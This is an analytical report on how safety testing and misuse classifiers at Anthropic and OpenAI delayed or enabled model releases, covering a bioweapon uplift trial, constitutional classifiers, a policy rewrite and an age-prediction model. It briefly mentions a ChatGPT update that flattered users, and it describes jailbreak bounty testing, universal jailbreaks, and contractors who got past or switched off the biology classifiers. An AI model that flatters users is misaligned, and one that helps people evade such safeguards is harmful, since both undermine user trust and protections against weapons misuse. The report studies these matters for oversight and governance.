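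### Why only one date moved

| Release | Time for testing | What a bad result was likely to change | Could OpenAI withdraw it? | What happened to the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Which version OpenAI launched | Yes | It held |
| o3, April 2025 | Days, according to the Financial Times's sources | The safeguards, or the decision to release | Yes | No known safety delay |
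| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI reports no shortage | Little, if it was only a tester's impression | Yes, and it did | It held |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Extra weeks | Whether to release at all | No | It moved by at least two weeks |

OpenAI's staff ran the tests in every case, so control of the tests alone cannot explain why one release was delayed. The open-weight model was unusual because a mistake could not be undone after release, as chief executive Sam Altman said when he announced the delay. It is not publicly known whether safety staff asked for the extra time or Altman decided on it unprompted.

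Other things made this launch easier to postpone. OpenAI planned to give the model away, so a delay probably cost it little revenue. It had already missed one launch date for a technical reason, so employees and customers may have cared less about a second delay. OpenAI still faced competition, however. Two rival models, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, came out after SecureBio had finished its tests, and OpenAI's researchers then had to compare their model with both, possibly during the delay.

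It may also have helped that the request was for more tests. A safety team that asks for two weeks of testing, rather than a cancelled launch, doesn't have to persuade leaders to give up the product. It also offers them a way to end the delay, as with the "time-boxes" at the social media company in Wang and colleagues' interviews. In return, the team more or less accepts that the launch will go ahead if the results are good. The worst-case study greatly improved OpenAI's understanding of its model's dangers and also gave the company its best argument for releasing the model.

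## Anthropic's red team and the ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Five months before OpenAI held back its open-weight model, Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days over a similar worry about biological weapons. The delay is the clearest publicly reported case of a red team's result changing a launch date.

According to a March 2026 TIME profile of Anthropic, summarised by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, five members of the company's Frontier Red Team learned the results of a controlled trial while at a conference in Santa Clara, California, in February 2025. The results indicated that an upcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They studied the data for hours in their hotel room but still weren't sure whether the model was safe. Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days. The model came out in late February, so the company had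 presumably planned to launch it in the middle of the month.

### The team behind the trial

*Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) describes a group of about 15 researchers who study how Claude could help someone cause harm, especially in biology, cybersecurity and tasks it carries out on its own. Logan Graham, who helped found the team in 2022 and now leads it, told Goldman that an ordinary security red team protects a company from outsiders, whereas his protects society from the company's products.

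The red team belongs to Anthropic's policy division, under co-founder Jack Clark, while the company's other safety teams report to its technical leaders. It also has a duty to publish its findings.

The team's tests matter to a launch because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to give each new model an AI Safety Level (ASL) and have the matching protections ready before release. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model needs ASL-3 protections if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it.

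Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the company's report on the model and its tests, explains who assigns the model's safety level. The Frontier Red Team tests the model and writes a report, which a second group, Alignment Stress Testing, independently reviews and critiques. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both documents and make the decision. The red team therefore runs the tests and gives advice, but has no authority to stop a launch.

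### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people compared with the tools they already had. Researchers give two groups the same task but let only one use the model, and graders mark everyone's work on the same scale. The uplift is the average score of the group with the model divided by that of the group without it. If people without the model average 20 points out of 100 and people with it average 50, the uplift is 2.5. Without the comparison group, researchers couldn't tell how many of the 50 points people could have scored with an ordinary web search.

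Anthropic gave participants 12 hours over two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources. The other also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed, which approximates what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing its refusals. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The trial included Anthropic employees and outsiders from a company called Sepal.

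| Participants | Average without Claude | Average with Claude | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal | 24% | 50% | About 2.1 |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% | About 2.1 |

One Anthropic employee using Claude scored 91%. But a single bad step can make a high-scoring plan fail, and even the best plan contained mistakes that would have ruined it. The trial also tested only planning, whereas a real attacker would need laboratory skills, materials and a lot of persistence.

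### Reading an unclear result

Before the trial, Anthropic decided that an average of 80% in the group with Claude would indicate ASL-3, and that an average below 50% would suggest the plans got several key steps wrong. The two groups scored 50% and 57%, which met neither threshold.

Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that an uplift ratio of 5 or more in a realistic trial would add significant risk, while 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. As a precaution, the company applied similar limits to its written trial, where the ratio of 2.1 was below the lower limit.

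The upper limit could not have applied in practice. Scores stop at 100% and employees without Claude averaged 27%, so the uplift could not have exceeded 3.7. The limit of 2.8 was reachable, since employees with Claude would have needed to average about 76%.

A small trial also leaves a wide margin of error. Among the employees, Anthropic reports a spread of 9 points without Claude and 20 points with it. If these are standard deviations and each group had ten people, the true uplift could plausibly lie between about 1.5 and 2.7, with the upper end just under the limit. With five people in each group, the range would be about 1.2 to 3.0, and the trial could not have ruled out an uplift above the limit.

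Anthropic says it set the 80% mark in advance but does not say whether it also set the limits on the ratio then. If it chose those limits after seeing the scores, the pass would be much less convincing, because the ratio was the only part of the trial with a clear result.

The team's other biology tests did not settle the question either.

| Test | What would have pointed to ASL-3 | What Claude 3.7 Sonnet did |
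|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks, done by the model with tools | Above 80% (below 50% would have ruled it out) | 69.7% |
| 33 expert-written questions on biological weapons | Matching or beating experts on 27 | Beat experts on 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert level in every specialism | Scored above the human baseline, about the same as the previous model |
| Four sets of laboratory-skills questions | Human level or better on all four | Scored so high that Anthropic no longer uses the test to rule out ASL-3 |

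Specialists from Deloitte also questioned the model over three days. They found that it was sometimes more accurate than its predecessor, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but still made errors that would have stopped a real attempt.

The best argument for releasing the model was probably that its predecessor, already on sale, had done about as well in the uplift trial, so withholding the new model would have done little to hinder an attacker. OpenAI later used similar reasoning about its open-weight model, and the argument has the same weakness in both cases.

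### What happened in the ten days

Anthropic does not mention a delay in the system card's account of the release decision, but the account fits TIME's story. The first results showed "complex patterns", so the red team and Alignment Stress Testing went through several rounds of criticism, revising their analyses each time. They kept gathering evidence and consulted outside experts on the final results. This work may well have filled the ten days. Anthropic then concluded that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 threshold and released it under ASL-2.

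The trial found that Claude roughly doubled people's scores, so the model could alarm its testers and still turn out to be far from the threshold a few days later. The testers had to work out whether it helped enough to matter. There seems to be no public record of which figure worried the five people in the hotel room.

Checking a surprising result takes longer in a trial with people than in an automated test, because another trial needs new participants, two days of their time, and grading. Anthropic tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet during development, partly to avoid late surprises, but it did not repeat the human trials on the final version. Instead, it checked that the final version's automated scores were in the same range as those of the version used in the trials.

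The decision could have delayed the release by about three months, much longer than the actual ten days. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had decided that the model needed ASL-3, its release would have had to wait for protections that Anthropic was still building and first used with Claude Opus 4 in May. The red team knew about this possible delay when it decided what to advise.

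### What held the release back

Because the red team owned the trial, it had evidence that the product team could not easily get elsewhere. A public benchmark would not have answered the question, and there was no time to hire an outside firm to repeat the trial. The trial was finished and its results were available to the people deciding on the launch, so the red team did not cause the delay by withholding anything. At a company without a relevant policy, managers could have launched on time despite the results, as OpenAI did with its flattering update two months later.

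Anthropic's policy made the unclear result harder to set aside. The company could not release the model until it had a safety level, and the people assigning the level needed the red team's report and the second team's criticism of it. A product manager who wanted to launch would have had to ask for a decision without the required documents.

Even so, the policy does not account for the length of the wait. Anthropic's description of the process does not specify how sure the red team must be. With an uplift of 2.1 and no workable plan from any participant, the chief executive and the officer could have defended an ASL-2 decision that evening. They seem to have been willing to wait for a better answer; otherwise the delay might have lasted only a day.

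Leaders can also choose to wait when no test has gone badly. In late 2026, shortly after Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He wanted time to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that he called the decision precautionary and said that no incident or specific concern had caused it. The company moved the start of training from November to January and reassigned dozens of staff from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. This delay was more than four times as long as the one in 2025, but it depended on Amodei's judgement, whereas the 2025 process required a test and a decision whether or not he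 was worried.

The policy probably mattered most in 2025, because it gave a team of about 15 people a way to bring an unclear result to the chief executive before the launch. It is harder to say how much power the team had. Emerson argued that power becomes visible only when somebody resists, and neither Hvylya nor Anthropic describes anyone at the company arguing for the original date. If everyone wanted to wait, the case is weak evidence of what would have happened in a dispute.

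### The red team's side of the bargain

The trial gave the red team more than a ten-day delay. In the system card, Anthropic said it was speeding up work on classifiers and monitoring, and warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 protections. This gave the people building those protections an early start and a clear reason for the work. According to Goldman, the red team's assessments later led Anthropic to release Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution.

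In return, the team had to resolve a difficult scientific question while the release of a finished model was on hold. If it had still been unsure after ten days, it would have had to ask for more time or settle for a weaker conclusion. Its final report supported the release, so Anthropic also used the trial that caused the delay in its public argument that the model was safe enough.

The team's place in the policy division may have made it easier to raise the alarm, since its managers were not responsible for releasing the model. But the team faces other pressures there. Jen Weedon, who researches red-teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the arrangement probably gives Anthropic leverage in Washington and that safety talk "doubles as strategy". Clark said the team's main purpose was to produce safety insights, though he expected its work to eventually lead to a far larger market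 for AI. The story of the ten-day delay helps Anthropic gain influence in Washington and build that market.

### How far to trust the account

The hotel-room story comes from people who work at Anthropic. The best known of them is Graham, who remembered it as "a fun and interesting day". Billy Perrigo and Harry Booth wrote the TIME profile. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, Booth recalls spending three days at the company's headquarters and interviewing nearly a dozen executives and researchers, and he thanks an Anthropic employee for arranging "deep access". The reporters also spoke to defence officials about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but those officials are unlikely to have known about a 2025 launch date.

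The system card is better evidence in one respect, because Anthropic published it a year before the profile and could not have written it to match the story. It describes confusing first results and extra rounds of review. But it comes from the same company and does not confirm the ten-day delay.

Later events have not shown whether the alarm was justified. In a 2026 report quoted by WDBO, a Florida radio station, Anthropic said that its 2025 models, such as Opus 4, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. This does not settle the question for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the trial tested whether a model could help people with only basic training, and a model that is useless to an expert may still teach a beginner a great deal.

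Herb Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told Goldman in September 2025 that the real test of Anthropic's seriousness would be whether it put its business second when its policy team raised legitimate national security concerns. He thought nobody could know yet. The February delay is some evidence that it would, but the delay lasted only ten days, and Anthropic still released the model it had planned.

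## Anthropic's misuse classifiers as a condition of release

After the ten-day delay of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic began preparing stronger protections for its next top model before it knew whether the model would need them. The main one was a misuse classifier aimed at biological weapons. Because the Responsible Scaling Policy tied release to having the right protections ready, the next major launch might depend on a classifier that a safety team was building.

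### How the classifiers work

Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team built the classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a system based on a "constitution", a plain-language list of what people may and may not get help with. In the version for chemical weapons, a user may ask about the properties of household chemicals but not how to acquire restricted ones. A language model writes many example conversations for each item on the list, and the researchers train other language models to tell permitted conversations from forbidden ones. If a new danger appears, the team can edit the list and generate new examples.

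The original system had two classifiers. One checked the user's request, and the other read the answer as the main model wrote it and stopped the answer if it looked harmful.

Anthropic mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Someone without training who wants to make a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions over a long time, so a single leaked fact would help very little. Anthropic did not aim to stop Claude from giving the chemical formula of sarin, which anyone can look up.

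Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for getting answers to ten forbidden questions. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests.

The researchers then trained a more lenient version and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked more than 95% of them, compared with 14% for the model alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model.

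The prototype classifier flagged the harmful answers one attacker obtained, but a mistake in the software around it let a little more text through after each flag, so the attacker seemed to have beaten the prototype completely. Anthropic later had a much larger version of this problem.

### Launching Claude Opus 4 without an answer

Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some biology tests, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved differently from any model they had examined. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and one of Sharma's co-authors, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company still wasn't sure the model was dangerous but could not rule it out.

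Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy required it to apply the higher standard to any model it had not yet found to be sufficiently far below the danger threshold. Anthropic therefore launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025 and kept testing whether the model needed them. It could remove the protections if the model did not.

In February, an unclear result had delayed the launch by ten days. In May, the protections were ready, so an equally unclear result no longer had to cause a delay. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) adds that judging a model takes longer as it gets closer to the threshold, so later models would probably have faced longer waits. In Emerson's terms, another safety team's classifier let the product team launch without waiting for the red team's verdict, which weakened the red team's influence over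 the launch date.

It is less clear whether the classifier itself delayed Opus 4. Kaplan told TIME earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finishing the safeguards, "We really don't want to impact customers." The launch and the safeguards were therefore ready at about the same time, but there seems to be no public record of an earlier planned launch date. The team had saved some time by testing the new classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a bounty programme before the launch.

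The classifiers were only part of ASL-3. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. Any of these measures could have been the last to be ready.

### Cost, false positives and scope

Once a release depends on a classifier, the classifier's owners have to satisfy customers and product staff as well as keep attackers out. Anthropic's published decisions show several compromises between these demands.

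At launch, the classifiers covered only biological weapons, one of the four kinds that ASL-3 concerns. Kaplan said that Anthropic aimed to block the most dangerous cases, such as weapons that might cause a pandemic, rather than every misuse of biology. According to Perrigo, the company did not want Claude to become less useful than its rivals.

Anthropic can also switch off parts of the classifier for customers that pass checks on their legitimacy, security and record, while continuing to monitor them. This makes sense for a vaccine laboratory, but it means the safety team has to run an approval process as well as a filter.

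Average rates understate the problem of false positives. At ten million requests a day, an extra 0.38% comes to 38,000 wrong refusals. If 1% of all requests concern biology and nearly all the wrong refusals fall on those, biologists would see about 38% of their requests fail, while most other customers would notice nothing.

A year after the first paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the earlier system's cost and refusal rate had limited its use. Sharma and colleagues had called the same figures practical for deployment. Several people worked on both papers, so the change in judgment probably reflects a year of experience with real products.

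The new system uses less compute because it examines only suspicious conversations closely. A very simple classifier, called a probe, uses numbers the main model already produces while writing its answer. It passes suspicious conversations to a larger classifier, which reads the request and the answer together. In an intermediate version without the probe, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of conversations. Screening therefore took about 43% of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

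Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives most of the figures below. The vulnerability counts for the earlier system come from Cunningham and colleagues, who tested their own version of it.

| | Earlier classifiers | 2026 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Wrong refusals at ten million requests a day | 38,000 | 5,000 |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
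| Serious vulnerabilities found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the new system requires 40 times less extra computing than an intermediate design they had tried after the earlier classifiers. That design added roughly 36% to computing, about 50% more than the earlier classifiers did, so the new system adds about 1%.

The savings are clear, but the evidence of better protection is weaker. At the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts should have turned up three or four serious vulnerabilities. Testers found one, which would happen by chance about one time in nine even if the new system were no better. They found no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours, but experts outside the bounty programme found some in the intermediate version, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

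Classifiers that need less compute help the safety team, because a product manager has less reason to resist a filter that adds 1% to compute use than one that adds 24%. The reduction doesn't seem to have weakened the protection. But pressure to refuse less can continue after the easy improvements run out. Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models in 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

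### Where the classifiers were not running

The Next Web's article mainly covers a risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. In it, the company disclosed that its classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors try out Claude and rate its answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model under these protections, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

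The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so nobody saw flagged conversations or could find them later without searching the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, often poorly. Anthropic admits that before April 2026 someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

The company then had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few could have had either a harmless or harmful purpose.

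Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public. It also concluded that other unknown gaps were now more likely. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models as very low without considering the contractor platforms, and it has since corrected that rating to low.

A few contractors on the same platforms also exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without any biological classifier blocking its answers. Anthropic cut off this access the day it found out.

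The Responsible Scaling Policy could make Anthropic wait for a classifier before selling a model, but nobody checked every other way of accessing that model. Colleagues elsewhere in the company could bypass the Safeguards Research Team's good classifier by changing a setting. Contractors probably needed unblocked answers for some work, such as red-teaming, but the setting unblocked answers for everyone on the platforms. Logging was also off, so the team had no easy way to notice the bypass.

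In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes controls it is developing to prevent a related problem, in which employees accidentally run AI agents with weaker safeguards. The company deserves credit for disclosing the gap. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who often criticises Anthropic, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal all of them.

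### The end of the pledge to pause

The gap was still open in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy that had made the classifiers a condition of release. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes a pledge from earlier versions that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures could not keep up. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February, dropped this commitment.

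According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that the danger from AI depends on what every leading company does, so if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, less careful competitors would take the lead and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the best models.

The second reason bears more directly on the classifiers. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed a threshold could bring expensive protections or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to decide that. This incentive already existed when the red team judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It could affect even honest people at the company by leading them to read an unclear test in the more convenient way.

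Critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Much of the argument concerns what Anthropic had promised. Holden Karnofsky, who championed the rewrite of the policy, joined Anthropic after it made the commitments and now thinks that making such specific ones was a mistake. In a LessWrong discussion titled *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment and that outsiders should hold the company to it. The commenter also pointed out that Karnofsky had once written a report in favour of "if-then commitments".

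GovAI's account suggests that the old rule did create a bad incentive, but removing the pause was not the only way to reduce it. A company that already has a classifier, and can run it for 1% extra computing, loses little by admitting that a model might be dangerous, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. The argument for removing the pause is stronger for protections that nobody has built yet, or that cost far more, such as security good enough to keep out a foreign government.

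Anthropic still has some obligation to wait. The new policy has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. A contributor to another LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic’s pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate*, reads it as still requiring a delay if Anthropic finds a serious danger while it has a lead of, for example, two months. If this reading is right, a safety team can't establish the need for a delay just by showing that its classifier is inadequate. Somebody also has to judge how far behind the competitors are, and the safety team has no special knowledge of that.

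### The delays of 2026

Anthropic's leaders continued to delay models after they removed the pledge. In *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei said in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety reasons. The delay ran from February to June, beginning in the same month as the new policy.

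Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, announced further delays. Reports of it often mix up two of them. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a single six-week delay to a model's release, but the passages it quotes and other reports show that Anthropic had postponed different things for different reasons.

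Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers". Staff had found that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models needed, which had delayed some launches. This is the clearest evidence that the state of a safety team's tool has changed Anthropic's release dates, though Amodei did not say in that passage which models were delayed or for how long.

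In the other delay, Anthropic moved pre-training of its next model, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, the main aims were to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Misuse classifiers were not among the reasons given, and would have been an odd one, because staff can improve a classifier while a model trains. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

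The company also used the time to move staff to safety work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, were joining the dozens already reassigned from model development. This is a large gain for a safety team, but the new staff come from groups that were waiting to start the next model, and they arrive with a target date in January.

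#### Who decided

Amodei announced the training delay and wrote of it as the company's decision. None of the news reports names a safety team, a committee or the board as its source, or says that anyone at Anthropic objected. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that the decision was at least a month old when Amodei announced it. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its stock market debut, that it had recently put off pre-training a new model "for more than a month".

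The newsletter's author also argues that nobody outside Anthropic could check the delay. Outsiders had not seen the original November date and would not see when training began, and Anthropic alone would decide when its safety work was good enough. The author still believes that the schedule changed in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

It is also unclear how much the delays set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But smaller-scale research continued during the pause and would make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models, including updates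 to Mythos and Fable, its top products. Tech Trenches dates the latest of these updates to 9 November, three weeks before the essay.

### Do the classifiers mainly speed up releases?

Some people argue that safeguards like these mostly help a company release dangerous models sooner. Anthropic's own researchers give the argument some support. Sharma and colleagues write that they aim to develop safeguards that "enable the wide deployment" of models with advanced scientific abilities. Anthropic told Perrigo that its policy gave it an economic incentive to finish safety measures in time, because it would lose customers if it could not release new models. Opus 4 probably reached the market earlier because the classifiers were ready.

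Whether Anthropic's misuse classifiers made the public less safe depends on what the company would have done without them. Let U be the harm from releasing a model with no classifier, k the share of that harm that remains with one, and p the chance that Anthropic would have held the model back if it had no classifier. The expected harm is k × U with the classifier and (1 − p) × U without it, so the classifier makes the public safer whenever k is less than 1 − p.

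If k is 20% and the company would have held the model back half the time, the classifier cuts the expected harm from 0.5U to 0.2U. If it would have done so nine times in ten, the classifier doubles the expected harm, from 0.1U to 0.2U. These figures leave out the model's benefits and the chance that a competitor will soon release something just as dangerous, which would make holding back less useful.

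The old pledge was supposed to bring p close to 1, so the objection was strongest in May 2025, when the pledge still bound Anthropic. The rewrite probably lowered p. That makes the classifiers more valuable to the public, because the company is now more likely to release the model without them. It also gives their owners less power over the release date, since a classifier that isn't ready no longer triggers a written promise to wait.

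Nobody knows the value of k. A classifier that blocks 95% of test attacks does not prevent 95% of the harm, because the most dangerous attackers are likely to keep trying. The classifier tests also would not have revealed the contractor gap, where k was 100%.

A wider form of the objection concerns competition. Amodei defends Anthropic by describing a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws other companies into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that safety at the "top" is still badly inadequate. If he is right, a classifier that works could still do harm by helping Anthropic stay in front.

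The pause in general releases is the best evidence against the narrower objection. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic had working classifiers and was no longer bound by its old pledge. If the classifiers' main purpose had been to get models out quickly, the company could have released the new models with the classifiers it had. It waited, although it may also have been thinking of its reputation and its new shareholders. The wait will be stronger evidence if Anthropic publishes the standard the classifiers had to meet and the scores they reached before the models went on sale.

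## OpenAI's age-prediction model and the postponed "adult mode"

Anthropic held back new models until its classifiers against weapons misuse improved. At OpenAI, only one ChatGPT feature was waiting on a classifier. The company wanted to let adults have erotic conversations with the chatbot, so it needed to know which users were adults. It announced the feature in October 2025, built a model to estimate users' ages, missed two launch dates and then shelved the feature. Most of what outsiders know about the reasons comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times.

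### From a promise to an indefinite hold

In May 2024, OpenAI was exploring whether ChatGPT could "responsibly" produce erotica and similar material in age-appropriate contexts, according to a company document quoted by Michigan Public (2024). In September 2025, OpenAI said it was working on age prediction, mainly to protect teenagers.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI introduced a council of outside experts on well-being. Hours later, chief executive Sam Altman wrote on X that the company had dealt with ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems, had new tools and could safely relax most restrictions. Futurism quotes his promise of "erotica for verified adults", planned for December. Altman had not warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. Critics included the investor Mark Cuban and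 the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI then moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. On 20 January it began rolling out age prediction, which Reuters linked to the company's preparations for adult content (*OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT*, 2026). Salivio called the system a prerequisite for the new mode (*OpenAI rolls out age checks ahead of ChatGPT adult mode*, 2026).

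In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode again without giving a new date. It said other products came first but that it still planned to release the feature. By then it had reduced the plan to text, with no erotic images, voice or video at launch. This avoided some of the worst risks, such as fake nude pictures of real people, but it did nothing to keep minors out, and people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone.

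On 25 March, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved adult mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) quotes the company's plan to do "long-term research" on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. OpenAI had previously promised to release the feature later, but now left open whether it would release it at all.

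The adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) noted that ChatGPT's restrictions on erotic requests remained in place. There seems to be no public report of a launch since then.

### How the model estimates age

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model considers how long an account has existed, the times of day when its owner is active, how the owner uses ChatGPT over time, and the owner's stated age. It also considers the subjects people discuss, according to The Indian Express' *Why ChatGPT is launching a teen version with stronger safeguards* (2026).

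If the model estimates that a user is probably under 18, ChatGPT limits sexual, romantic and violent role play, graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and some other material. It does the same if the estimate is uncertain or there is too little information to make one. Adults whom the model mistakes for teenagers can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

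Teenagers who give their real age at sign-up get the protections automatically, so the model matters most for minors who claim to be adults.

Most of the misuse classifiers in the earlier cases classify requests or conversations, but the age-prediction model classifies accounts, so a mistake can last much longer. If the model classified a 15-year-old as an adult, adult mode would be available in every conversation until the estimate changed.

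### Two kinds of error

The model can misclassify minors as adults or adults as minors. OpenAI can reduce either error by changing the confidence threshold for treating someone as a minor, but this increases the other error.

Suppose ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 and 800 million adult users, and the model scores each account from 0 to 100 on how likely its owner is to be a minor. The percentages below are invented, except the 12% rate in the first row, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

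| ChatGPT treats a user as a minor if the score is above | Minors treated as adults | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12%, or 12 million | 3%, or 24 million |
| 30 | 6%, or 6 million | 8%, or 64 million |
| 10 | 1%, or 1 million | 25%, or 200 million |

An adult misclassified as a minor can correct the mistake with a selfie, but a minor misclassified as an adult has no reason to report it. This favours a low cut-off for classifying users as minors, as does OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), which ranks teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when they conflict. But a low cut-off makes many more adults choose between sending a selfie to another company and losing part of the product. People who want erotic conversations may be particularly reluctant to identify themselves, so the safest cut-off would also shrink adult mode's market.

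A better model can reduce one error without increasing the other. In early tests, OpenAI's separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse flagged 48% fewer images and still found as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*. Age is probably harder to judge, since a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old in the same class may use ChatGPT in almost the same way.

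In August 2026, child-safety experts complained that OpenAI had not published either error rate for its age model, according to 24tv.ua's *ChatGPT для подростков уже запущен, но у экспертов есть серьезные сомнения*. In October, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit, published a test in which its researchers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. The prompts mentioned homework, puberty and middle school, and some said the user was 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the users' supposed ages in its replies but never switched the accounts to the teenage version, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*.

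The test does not give an error rate, because adults were pretending to be teenagers and the real model also uses signals such as the time of day. Still, someone who repeatedly says they are 13 should be an easy case. According to Daily Sabah's *ChatGPT for Teens deemed ‘unacceptable risk’ to children*, OpenAI disputed the wider assessment, saying much of the testing may have taken place before parental controls were fully active. Inactive parental controls would not explain why the age model missed such plain statements. Common Sense Media said it had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the teenage features were fully launched.

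### The figure of 12 million

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction model had at times classed about 12% of minors as adults, and that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. At that rate, the model would class about 12 million of them as adults.

This number is only a rough estimate of how many minors adult mode would have reached. The 12% rate applied "at one point", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, and may have improved since. It is unclear which minors OpenAI tested. If the rate applies only to those who had signed up as adults, and half of all minors had done so, the number falls to 6 million, many of whom would never have asked for erotica.

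The Financial Times reported an error rate of about 10%. The Next Web takes this to mean that the model misjudges one user in ten, which would include adults mistaken for teenagers. The two newspapers may therefore have been describing different measurements.

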